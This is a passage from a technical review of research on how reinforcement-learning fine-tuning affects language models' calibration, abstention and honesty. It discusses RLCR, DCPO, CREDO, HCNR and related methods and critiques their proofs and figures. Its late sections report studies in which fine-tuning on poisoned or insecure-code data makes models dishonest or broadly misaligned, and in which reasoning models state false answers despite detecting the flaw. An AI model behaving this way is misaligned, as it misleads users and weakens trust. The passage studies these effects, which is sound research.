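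To distinguish interference from a learned policy, the researchers would run the experiment on both of Shi, Zhao and Song's training mixtures and split each update into the parts contributed by each type of response. If the model has learned a policy of always answering, most of the harm should come from the parts that penalize "I don't know", and the contribution from that response should become beneficial in the mixture where a tenth of the problems reward it. If mathematics training merely disturbs the weights, the parts from right and wrong solutions should do similar harm under both mixtures. The split would be imperfect because making a right solution more likely also makes every other response to that problem less likely, including "I don't know".

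A rough version of this test needs no new training. Tülu 3's developers released the weights from before and after each stage, so anyone could multiply the gradient of $U$ before the RL stage by the change in the weights over that stage, then compare this prediction with the measured change in abstention.

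## Must accuracy be paid for with calibration?

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed the gradients for accuracy and calibration on a single trained task. They argue that the structure of RLVR makes models overconfident, and that in an overconfident model the two gradients oppose each other. If so, a developer who wants more accuracy must accept worse calibration on the same task, unless the training separates the two. Nobody seems to have compared one task's gradient with a calibration gradient on another task.

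In one paper, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO training on mathematics. The paper reports these averages for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, of which the trained model solved about 42%. Expected calibration error (ECE) cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the trained model's ECE should have been at least 0.55. The paper's tables give 0.37 for token-probability confidence and 0.52 for verbalized confidence, so the averages may come from other problems.

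Across five mathematics tests, GRPO lowered the ECE of verbalized confidence from 0.435 to 0.372 because accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. Discrimination got worse, with AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.532. The paper bases its claim of worse calibration on a variant of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probabilities, this variant rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's formula, the variant cannot exceed ECE, but the ECE for token probabilities was 0.248 after training, so the published values must come from some other calculation.

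### Does rewarding right answers force certainty?

Ma and colleagues first consider the usual right-or-wrong reward. The expected reward on a question $x$ is the total probability of the correct responses,

$$J_{\text{acc}} = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y \mid x).$$

Ma and colleagues state that any model maximizing the reward for correct answers puts all its probability on a single response, which they call mode collapse. Their appendix proves a weaker claim. A model that splits its probability 60% to 40% between two correct solutions also earns the full reward, so a model can maximize the reward without collapsing. A model that did collapse onto a correct solution would be right every time on that question, and its certainty would be justified. The overconfidence must therefore come from questions the model still gets wrong. Ma and colleagues suggest that extreme preferences learned on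 one problem persist on similar problems with different answers, which is plausible but does not follow from the proof.

Accuracy and calibration conflict when a model samples its answers and its token probabilities also serve as its confidence. In the earlier example, option A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. A model that samples A with probability 0.7 is well calibrated but is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Always answering A raises accuracy to 70%, but it also raises the token probability to 100%, which makes the model overconfident.

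Even this conflict is avoidable. The first model could always give its most probable answer instead of sampling, which would make it right 70% of the time without changing its probabilities. The second could answer A and state 70% confidence. The "non-calibratable" regime that Xiao and colleagues described concerns the probabilities of the answer options, so it does not restrict a confidence that the model reports separately.

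### Testing the gradient theorem

The theorem about opposing gradients uses a general measure of confidence. Let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to the response, between 0 and 1. Accuracy is $a = \mathbb{E}[R]$ and average confidence is $c = \mathbb{E}[\phi]$. A loss $\ell(c,a)$ penalizes the gap between them. Ma and colleagues prove that if $c > a$, and right responses tend to carry more confidence, then

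$$\langle \nabla a,\, -\nabla \ell \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R,\phi) < 0.$$

The inner product here uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which is what turns it into a covariance.

Training changes both $c$ and $a$, but the appendix differentiates the loss only through $c$, as if accuracy stayed fixed. For the squared gap $(c-a)^2$, differentiating through both gives

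$$\langle \nabla a,\, -\nabla (c-a)^2 \rangle = -2(c-a)\,\bigl[\text{Cov}(R,\phi) - \text{Var}(R)\bigr].$$

The covariance equals $a(1-a)$ times the difference between average confidence on right and on wrong responses. That difference is at most 1, and $\text{Var}(R) = a(1-a)$, so the bracket is never positive. It is zero only if the model is always right, is always wrong, or has a confidence of 1 in every right response and 0 in every wrong one. In the last case, the model is not overconfident. The two gradients therefore agree in any overconfident model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

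Suppose a model is right 50% of the time and states 90% confidence on right answers and 80% on wrong ones. Its average confidence is 85%, which exceeds its accuracy by 35 percentage points. If training raises accuracy to 60% and the model still states the same confidence on right and wrong answers, its average confidence rises to 86% and the gap shrinks to 26 points. The conflict in the theorem comes from comparing the new confidence of 86% with the old accuracy of 50%, which makes the gap seem to grow to 36 points.

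Both calculations assume that training can adjust the probability of each response independently. Training cannot fully do this in a real network, so neither calculation establishes what happens in practice.

The theorem does identify a risk in some training methods. If an algorithm treats accuracy as a fixed target and applies the calibration signal to the whole response, it can lower average confidence by making confident responses rarer. Confident responses are right more often, so this also lowers accuracy. The conflict comes from which tokens receive the calibration signal, and a different training method can avoid it.

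### One reward for both

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put both objectives into a single reward. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$. It then receives

$$r = R - (q - R)^2,$$

the usual reward for correctness minus a Brier penalty. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. On any one question, the same behaviour is best for both objectives.

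The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with an honest stated confidence of 80% has an expected reward of −0.16, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, saw a related failure with a different calibration reward, which is higher when right answers agree with each other and wrong ones disagree. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on that reward alone, its accuracy fell from 19% to about 3%.

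If a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, replaced the Brier term, the model would score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. In a second experiment, they trained on mathematics. The table gives accuracy and the ECE of verbalized confidence.

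| Training | On the trained subject | On untrained question sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (compared with HotpotQA training) | 39.7% / 0.53 | 53.3% / 0.40 |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 63.0% / 0.37 | 53.9% / 0.46 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% / 0.03 | 56.2% / 0.21 |
| None (compared with mathematics training) | 56.1% / 0.39 | 47.8% / 0.45 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 72.9% / 0.26 | 52.5% / 0.49 |
| RLCR on mathematics | 72.7% / 0.10 | 50.9% / 0.25 |
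| SFT, then RLCR on mathematics | 72.2% / 0.08 | 43.8% / 0.18 |

On the trained subjects, RLCR's accuracy was less than one point below RLVR's. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

### Why RLCR sometimes loses accuracy

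RLCR appeared to reduce accuracy more when Ma and colleagues tried it. Their RLCR model averaged 56.5% on the five mathematics tests, against 60.4% for GRPO. But GRPO's average fell to 57.4% when the prompt included a request for the model's confidence, so the prompt may account for much of the difference.

Their theorem does not explain the loss. RLCR scores each response against its own outcome, and an overconfident model incurs a larger Brier penalty on wrong answers than on right ones. In the example above, a wrong answer stated at 0.8 confidence loses 0.64 and a right one stated at 0.9 loses 0.01. The penalty therefore adds to the incentive to answer correctly.

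A likelier cause is the way GRPO normalizes rewards within a group. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong, a model trained by GRPO with a correctness-only reward learns nothing from them. Under RLCR, their rewards still differ if their stated confidence differs. Suppose seven responses give a confidence of 0.9 and the eighth, also wrong, gives 0.8. After normalization, the eighth scores 2.65, the same as a single right answer among seven wrong ones under the correctness-only reward. If the RLCR runs used this normalization, training reinforced some wrong reasoning only because the response stated slightly lower confidence. Ma and colleagues also found that gradient sizes fluctuated more with RLCR than with their own method, which fits this explanation.

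### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

That method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), keeps the two signals apart:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1. It does this eight times for each problem.
2. The reasoning part of each response earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The confidence part loses the absolute difference between the stated number and a target. The target is the average of the response's own result (1 or 0) and the accuracy of the whole group.
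4. The algorithm normalizes each kind of reward separately within the group.
5. A mask applies the reasoning reward only to reasoning tokens and the confidence reward only to confidence tokens. Both still update the same weights.

If three of eight responses are right, the target is 0.69 for a right response and 0.19 for a wrong one. Using the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy than using 1 or 0 alone.

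DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. The paper highlights the drop from the untrained model's ECE of 0.435, but the drop is smaller when compared with GRPO, which had similar accuracy and an ECE of 0.372. RLCR's ECE of 0.139 was nearly as good as DCPO's, so DCPO's main advantage over RLCR was accuracy. When the signals were not separated, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

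The confidence reward has a flaw, however. Ma and colleagues prove that their approach gives calibrated confidence under a proper scoring rule, one that rewards honest probabilities most. The reward uses an absolute difference, which is not a proper scoring rule because the median of the possible targets minimizes it, not the mean. If the model cannot tell which three of its eight responses are right, the confidence that earns the most reward on average is 0.19 for each, although each has a 0.375 chance of being right.

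Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reran these methods on Qwen3-8B with three random seeds, seven mathematics tests and longer responses. They also tested their own method, CREDO. The table gives accuracy and ECE from both studies for prompts that asked the model to state its confidence.

| Method | Original study | Later rerun |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.4% / 0.435 | 43.9% / 0.472 |
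| GRPO | 57.4% / 0.372 | 70.6% / 0.199 |
| RLCR | 56.5% / 0.139 | 68.2% / 0.159 |
| DCPO | 60.8% / 0.128 | 72.2% / 0.217 |
| CREDO | not tested | 75.2% / 0.103 |

In the rerun, DCPO kept its accuracy but lost its advantage in ECE. It still ranked answers better than GRPO, with an AUROC of 0.848 against 0.775.

### Reading confidence from a separate output

CREDO does not ask the model to write a number. The model writes its answer and an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and the software then reads the logits of two tokens reserved for this purpose, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is

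$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}.$$

Sampling the stated confidence adds noise. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model states 0.9 half the time and 0.5 otherwise. Its expected Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.21 if it always stated the average, 0.7. Models can avoid this penalty by always writing the same number for a given response, but in practice they reuse a few numbers for right and wrong answers alike. CREDO's value varies continuously and is a differentiable function of the weights, so training can reduce its error directly instead of through a reward. The loss is the squared difference from a target like DCPO's. In the example with three right responses out of eight, this loss is lowest at the correct value, 0.375.

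CREDO also gives more weight to responses whose outcome was far from the predicted confidence, such as confident mistakes. Removing this weighting lowered mathematics accuracy from 75.3% to 72.1% in the one seed tested.

CREDO seems to improve calibration without lowering accuracy, but it may not raise accuracy much. Fan and colleagues used the coefficients that gave the highest accuracy on the reported tests. With other positive weights on the calibration loss, accuracy was between 70.8% and 71.6%, about the same as GRPO's, while ECE stayed between 0.089 and 0.123.

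### Improving the ranking

A developer who wants to pick the best of several attempts needs a good ranking more than calibrated numbers. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, take the average log-probability per token, $f$, as the confidence in a response. They show that, for a given set of sampled responses, GRPO's gradient is the same as that of

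$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f_1 - f_2)(R_1 - R_2)\bigr].$$

This objective rewards a wider gap between right and wrong responses, but it gives a pair that is already far apart as much weight as a pair in the wrong order, so maximizing it does not guarantee the best ranking. The paper's abstract calls the resulting harm inevitable. The proof does not establish that, although the ranking did get worse in the paper's GRPO runs.

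Their method, CAPO, replaces this objective with a logistic loss, which gives more weight to misranked pairs. With the setting they used for the 7-billion-parameter model, a pair misranked by 0.5 gets a weight of 0.73, while a pair ranked correctly by 1.5 gets 0.05. CAPO also ignores right answers to which the original model assigned very low probability, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it assigned very high probability, since their reasoning may be mostly sound.

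On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model's ranking score was 0.79, compared with 0.54 after GRPO, at similar or better accuracy. This score is based on comparisons between responses to the same problem, so it does not directly measure whether the model can tell which problems it will fail. Wang and colleagues did not measure ECE and tested only mathematics.

### Moving along the front or moving the front

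Some methods only move a model along the Pareto front between accuracy and calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) arranges reward functions from those that encourage overconfidence to those that encourage underconfidence. Rewards nearer the overconfident end favoured accuracy, while those nearer the underconfident end favoured calibration. ECE and the Brier score stopped improving partway towards the underconfident end. Having a trained model abstain below a confidence threshold also trades correct answers for fewer errors, as does training on a larger share of unanswerable problems.

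In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, RLCR greatly reduced ECE with almost no loss of accuracy. In the rerun by Fan and colleagues, GRPO, RLCR and DCPO seemed to trade calibration for accuracy, since the more accurate methods also had higher ECE. CREDO had higher accuracy and lower ECE than all three. DCPO did improve the trade-off between accuracy and calibration in its original study, and CAPO improved the trade-off between accuracy and ranking.

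A model's Brier score can improve when its accuracy falls, so a better score does not by itself show that a method has moved the front. If a perfectly calibrated model's chance of success drops from 50% to 30% on every question, its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21. The full RLCR reward would drop from 0.25 to 0.09, so a developer deciding when to stop training should use that reward or consider accuracy and calibration together.

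Arora and colleagues tested abstention by comparing their own method, which gives partial credit for declining to answer, with RLCR plus a confidence threshold. Their method solved more mathematics problems at any given error rate. In Minesweeper, partial credit for surviving without finishing raised the share of puzzles solved from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the share lost to mines from 17.0% to 6.0%. The researchers suggest that caution kept the model in positions from which it could still win. With the same credit, a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned never to finish a puzzle.

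### What this implies for untrained tasks

The proofs in these papers concern questions that the training rewards, so they guarantee nothing about other tasks. But experiments by Damani and colleagues show that training can improve accuracy on one task without harming calibration on others. RLVR on HotpotQA raised ECE on the untrained question sets from 0.40 to 0.46, while accuracy there hardly changed. RLCR reached almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA and lowered the untrained ECE to 0.21.

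The rise under RLVR was a side effect, because the model did not have to state its confidence during that training. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence on untrained questions rose from about 93% to nearly 100%.

Other studies found less harm or none. When Fan and colleagues trained with GRPO on mathematics, ECE on programming problems fell from 0.418 to 0.315, and accuracy rose. Their prompts asked for an analysis of possible errors before the confidence estimate, which may have helped. Yu and colleagues measured confidence by how well 16 sampled answers agreed. After RLVR on HotpotQA, average ECE on three question sets not used in training rose by 0.030 for Llama and 0.008 for Mistral, and did not change for Qwen.

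Training for calibration can also reduce accuracy on other tasks. When Damani and colleagues added a short supervised fine-tuning stage before RLCR on mathematics, expected calibration error on questions the model wasn't trained on fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those questions fell by seven points. They suspect catastrophic forgetting.

Separating the rewards on the trained task did not reliably protect calibration on other tasks. In tests by Fan and colleagues, models trained on mathematics with DCPO had an ECE of 0.330 on programming problems, no better than the 0.315 with GRPO, while RLCR gave 0.228 and CREDO 0.138. After training on programming, DCPO had a lower ECE on mathematics than GRPO, 0.205 against 0.335.

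## Does the model lose its sense of what it knows, or only stop saying so?

A model that stops declining unanswerable questions after fine-tuning may have lost the internal information that separates them from answerable ones, or it may still have that information but no longer act on it. If the information is lost, the developer would have to teach the model to detect such questions again, with examples from many subjects. If the information is still there, a small correction might restore abstention on every subject, including those the developer didn't test.

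### A quick recovery and a surviving signal

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* argues that a fine-tuned model keeps its sense of what it knows and only stops saying so. Shi and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the "hallucination tax" study) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA. The model then did much worse on FalseQA, a test that includes questions with false premises. When the researchers trained it on examples of saying "I don't know", its score recovered substantially within 60 gradient updates. They argue that a model relearning the limits of its knowledge from scratch would need far more training.

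That argument needs a comparison with a model that had never learned to decline, which the study does not report. If such a model improved just as much in 60 updates, the speed would show only that declining is easy to teach.

The score itself is also doubtful, because the model mostly learned to refuse more. After the full course of this training, F1 on FalseQA rose from 56.51 to 68.59, but the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions narrowed from 23.34 points to 20.93. If the test has equal numbers of both kinds, these figures imply that refusals rose from about 50% to 86% on the unanswerable questions and from about 26% to 65% on the answerable ones.

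The second piece of evidence comes from inside the model. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these vectors. For a hidden state $h(x)$, it computes

$$p(\text{unanswerable} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot h(x) + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and training sets only $w$ and $b$. Shi and colleagues trained probes on the original model's hidden states, then applied them to the fine-tuned model without retraining. The probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a high AUROC, both after LoRA training and after training of all the weights. The signal had therefore survived in roughly its original form.

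Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found similar stability in a related signal, whether a statement is true. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version, which had received far broader training than fine-tuning on one question-answering set. On six sets of statements, probes trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's hidden states about as accurately as probes trained on the Instruct model itself. The base-model probes scored between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher.

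Du and colleagues also found one signal that did not survive: the direction in the hidden states that controls refusal of harmful requests. Adding the Instruct model's own direction made that model refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Refusing harmful requests is different from abstention, but the result shows that we can't assume a signal survives without checking.

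### What a surviving signal proves

A probe can still separate answerable from unanswerable questions with a perfect AUROC after the model's abstention rate falls sharply. Suppose a model declines a question with probability $\sigma(d + s)$, where $d$ is −2 for answerable questions and +2 for unanswerable ones, and $s$ is a general tendency to decline. If fine-tuning lowers $s$ from 0 to −4 and leaves $d$ unchanged, the probability of declining an unanswerable question falls from about 88% to 12%, but a probe that reads $d$ still has an AUROC of 1.

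| Type of question | Declined at s = 0 | Declined at s = −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 12% | 0.2% |
| Unanswerable | 88% | 12% |

All the scores have shifted by the same amount, so the unanswerable questions still score four units higher than the answerable ones, and a probe that reads $d + s$ ranks them as well as before. Raising $s$ by 4 would repair the model completely without teaching it anything about the questions.

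Real probe results are compatible with this account but don't establish it. A question with a false premise often combines things that rarely appear together, and a probe could detect that unusual combination even in a model that had never learned to decline. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that more complex uncertainty probes generally did worse than linear ones on new data, and suggests that the complex probes learn patterns specific to one dataset.

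Fine-tuning can also create its own signal in a model's activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fine-tuned five models on wrong answers and used probes to separate honest from dishonest conditions. The probes' AUROC was 0.162 to 0.275 higher on the fine-tuned models than on the untuned ones. The probes may have detected traces of the fine-tuning rather than a stronger representation of honesty, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

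Changing a model's hidden states and observing the output is a stronger test than only reading them. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) ran this test on seven models of up to seven billion parameters. For each model, they found the direction in its hidden states that separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions, then pushed the hidden state along it by six amounts. None of the 42 combinations of model and amount turned a wrong answer into a right one.

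This result is weak evidence about abstention, because the test required the push to produce the correct fact. If the model never learned who won an election, no general change in its state will supply the name. Roy and colleagues did not test whether the push could produce "I don't know". In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, ordinary token-probability confidence detected errors better than the probe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.752 for confidence and 0.671 for the probe. On these questions, the probes gave no evidence of knowledge beyond what the output probabilities already reflected.

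*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports more success with honesty. Adding an honesty direction from a well-behaved model to a version that narrow fine-tuning on poisoned data had made dishonest raised its score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 46.2% to 79.4%. A direction found before the fine-tuning could still control behaviour afterwards, which a probe alone cannot show.

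### A repair that restores a fifth of the weights

If fine-tuning damages only the expression of uncertainty, undoing part of the weight change might be enough. Shi and colleagues built such a repair, called Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration (HCNR). It needs the original weights, 128 examples of honest behaviour and 128 examples from the fine-tuning task, and it works in five steps:

1. For each neuron, average the squared gradient of the loss over the honesty examples to get an importance score, $s_{\text{hon}}$. Do the same on the task examples to get $s_{\text{task}}$.
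2. Rank the neurons in each layer by $s_{\text{hon}} \log(s_{\text{hon}}/s_{\text{task}})$ and keep the top half as candidates. A neuron with scores of 4 and 1 gets 5.5, while one with scores of 4 and 4 gets zero, because restoring it could hurt the task.
3. Select the 40% of layers in which fine-tuning moved the candidates furthest relative to their original size.
4. Give the candidates in those layers their original weights back. This changes 20% of the model's parameters.
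5. Adjust the restored weights to compensate for the neurons that keep their new values.

The last step matters because fine-tuning changes weights together. Suppose a layer computes a weighted sum of two inputs, both equal to 1 on the honesty examples. Its original weights are 1 and 2, so it outputs 3. Fine-tuning changes the weights to 0 and 2.6, which lowers the output to 2.6. Restoring only the first weight to 1 gives 3.6, which is further from 3 than 2.6 was. Setting it to 0.4 instead gives 3. HCNR calculates such corrections from the curvature of the output error on the honesty examples.

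The table shows averages over five abstention tests for the model tuned on HotpotQA. The refusal gap is the same measure as in the FalseQA figures above.

| Repair | F1 | Refusal gap (points) | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7% |
| Examples of abstention in the prompt | 25.6 | 14.3 | 30.7% |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into the fine-tuning | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.2% |
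| SFT on "I don't know" examples afterwards | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1% |
| DPO on such examples | 71.5 | 37.4 | 29.0% |
| ORPO (SFT and preference tuning combined) | 70.3 | 39.9 | 29.6% |
| HCNR | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3% |

HCNR did best on both abstention measures, with almost no loss of accuracy on the task. When applied after fine-tuning on medical questions, it raised the average refusal gap from 34.6 to 46.2 points. It took about four minutes, compared with nine for SFT and 43 for DPO, and the other methods that trained the model afterwards used 5,000 to 9,000 examples.

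The improvement was uneven. On FalseQA, the test used in the original argument, HCNR narrowed the gap from 23.3 to 17.6 points. By the same calculation as before, the repaired model would refuse about 70% of the answerable questions there.

Shi and colleagues report that HCNR recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty, but they don't explain the calculation. Calculating the share recovered requires the original model's scores, which their main comparison omits. HCNR's F1 was 40% higher than the damaged model's after HotpotQA training and 28% higher after medical training, an average of 34%. The published figure may therefore be a relative improvement over the damaged model rather than the share of lost honesty recovered.

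Their ablations also weaken the idea that particular neurons govern honesty. When they restored the same number of randomly chosen neurons and kept the compensation step, the model still got about two-thirds of the F1 gain and about half of the gain in the refusal gap. Much of the benefit came from moving the layers' outputs on honesty examples back towards those of the original model, regardless of which neurons were restored. The results still support the view that the original behaviour is recoverable.

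### Reasoning models that notice the flaw and answer anyway

A reasoning model's trace may show doubt that its final answer leaves out. Kirichenko and colleagues found doubt more often in reasoning traces than in final answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this more closely in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, testing five open reasoning models on the unanswerable mathematics problems from the "hallucination tax" study. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

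When a model failed, it either made up the missing fact and solved the problem or kept reasoning until it ran out of its 10,000 tokens. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the five models, declined 17% of the problems, made up an answer to 28% and never finished the other 55%. Qwen3-14B, the strongest, declined 54%.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts at many points and asked for an answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model replied "I don't know" at least once. Repeated asking inflates this figure, since a model with a 10% chance of declining at each of ten interruptions would decline at least once 65% of the time. To rule out lucky replies, they also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and most of the explanations were correct. But that request tells the model the problem is flawed, so it only tests whether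 the model can then find the flaw.

Their probes, which were trained on hidden states from the reasoning, avoid this difficulty. They reached an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.94 on held-out problems and became more accurate as the reasoning went on. They may partly be detecting the text itself, since once a model has written that a quantity is missing, its hidden states will reflect that sentence.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues inserted an instruction whenever the probe flagged a problem as unanswerable. The instruction told the model to stop and say "I don't know" if its reasoning depended on missing information. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then declined 74% of the unanswerable problems, up from 21%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%. When the model's own interim "I don't know" triggered the instruction instead, the model declined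 only 42% of the unanswerable problems. This model's hidden states held usable information that its interim answers did not express.

The study shows a gap between detecting a flaw and acting on it. It does not show that reasoning training caused the gap, because it did not test the models that these reasoning models were built from.

### Suppressed first, lost later

Whether a signal survives may depend on how long fine-tuning lasts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in six equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six.

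The excluded expansions soon fell from about half of the models' output to almost nothing, but the models could still interpret them. Replacing a permitted expansion in the input with an excluded one hardly changed the hidden state, and predictions stayed accurate. This ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate $\eta$. The number of steps needed to suppress the behaviour grew as $1/\eta$, as expected when every update pushes in the same direction. The number of steps before the representations decayed grew as $1/\eta^2$, as expected when random noise in the updates accumulates. With a third of the learning rate, suppression takes three times as many steps but decay takes nine times as many. A developer who uses a low learning rate and stops once the new behaviour appears should therefore damage the representations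 less. A penalty for moving away from the starting weights delayed or prevented the decay.

Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a small model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before the hundredth step, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that step. It recovered its French immediately when the researchers brought French text back into training before then, but relearned it much less well when they did so later.

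By this account, the quick recovery after HotpotQA training would belong to the early phase, and the same repair might fail after much longer training. But Luo and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, and they saw the separation only in limited cases in larger models trained to write code.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

A model could stop abstaining because one general tendency has changed. Overconfidence might have an equally simple cause, since some neurons act much like a temperature setting. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and several other models.

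Just before a model computes its logits, a normalization step divides the final hidden state by its standard deviation. Entropy neurons write to directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. This makes the hidden state longer, so the normalization shrinks the rest of it. Suppose the part that determines the logits has length 3 and produces logits of 4, 2 and 0. If the neurons add a perpendicular part of length 4, the total length becomes 5 and the logits shrink by a factor of 3/5, to 2.4, 1.2 and 0. The top option's probability falls from 0.87 to 0.72, but the answer stays the same.

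Weaker entropy neurons would therefore produce the overconfidence that follows instruction tuning. Du and colleagues looked for such a change in five pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families. In each model they picked the ten final-layer neurons that best fit the description of an entropy neuron. The two models in each pair shared eight to ten of these neurons, and the neurons' weights had barely changed. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

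The comparison rules out less than that, because Du and colleagues compared only the neurons' output weights. A neuron adds $n_i w_i$ to the hidden state, where $w_i$ is its fixed output weight vector and $n_i$ is how strongly it fires on a given input. If fine-tuning changed earlier layers so that the same neurons fired half as strongly, the model would become more confident, but the comparison would not detect the change. Recording how strongly the neurons fire on the same questions before and after tuning would show whether this happened.

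A different candidate for verbalized confidence comes from *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which traced inflated confidence statements in two three-billion-parameter models to a compact set of components in the middle and later layers. At least 80% of these components were the same across datasets, so damage to them could affect stated confidence on many subjects. Both models were already instruction-tuned, however, and the finding doesn't show which training stage produced the inflation.

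### How a shared direction could carry the damage

The tendency $s$ in the earlier example has a counterpart in research on model personality. *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), identifies directions in a model's hidden states that correspond to traits such as flattery or hallucination (inventing facts). Fine-tuning on flawed data from one domain can move a model along such a direction. Because the model uses the same direction in every context, the shift also changes its behaviour outside that domain. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) draw on this work in *Where is the Mind?* to explain why training on insecure code can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

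*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested part of this idea without further training. It subtracted a model's hidden states from those of its fine-tuned version and added the resulting vector during generation. This caused harmful behaviour across unrelated kinds of task, so a simple shift in hidden states can be enough to spread the effects of fine-tuning.

A shared direction would explain how abstention can collapse without any conflict between tasks. Suppose mathematics and history questions share the tendency $s$. The loss for answering an answerable question is $-\log(1 - \sigma(d+s))$, and its slope with respect to $s$ is $\sigma(d+s)$. At $s = 0$ the slope is 0.12 for both subjects, so the two gradients point the same way and lowering $s$ reduces both losses. Only the loss for declining unanswerable history questions, $-\log\sigma(d+s)$, has the opposite slope,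 −0.12. A developer who compared the gradients for mathematics and ordinary history questions would find no conflict, and PCGrad would leave the update unchanged, even as abstention on unanswerable history questions fell from 88% to 12%.

The same mechanism would explain why a few unanswerable mathematics problems restored refusals on factual questions in the "hallucination tax" study. Those problems would have raised the shared tendency to refuse.

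Chen and Arditi recommend protecting against such shifts with a method they call preventative steering. The developer adds the unwanted vector to the hidden states during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. If fitting the data requires $s = -4$ and the added vector supplies −3, the weights need to learn only the remaining −1, so $s = -1$ after the vector is removed.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested the method on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the models on examples of either flattery or hallucination, with steering of varying strength. Without steering, trait scores rose from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, hallucination scores were still 70% and 77% in the Qwen models and 95% in Llama. Changing the steering strength shifted MMLU accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

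The side effects on safety were larger than the effect on hallucination. In models trained on hallucination data, the strongest steering cut the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B and from 61% to 22% in Llama. The hallucination data had probably weakened refusals, since the same models trained on flattery data had success rates of only 8% to 48%. Steering against flattery had small, inconsistent effects. It raised Llama's HarmBench success rate from 8.2% to 11.9% and increased compliance with unsafe requests on another test from 42% to 59% in the larger Qwen model. Each figure comes from a single run.

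These results suggest that hallucination and refusal of harmful requests partly share a direction, so a narrow correction for one can change the other. They also count against the simplest version of the theory, in which one direction carries the whole trait. If that were true, strong steering along the direction should have prevented most of the hallucination. It did not, though steering at a single layer may have been too weak.

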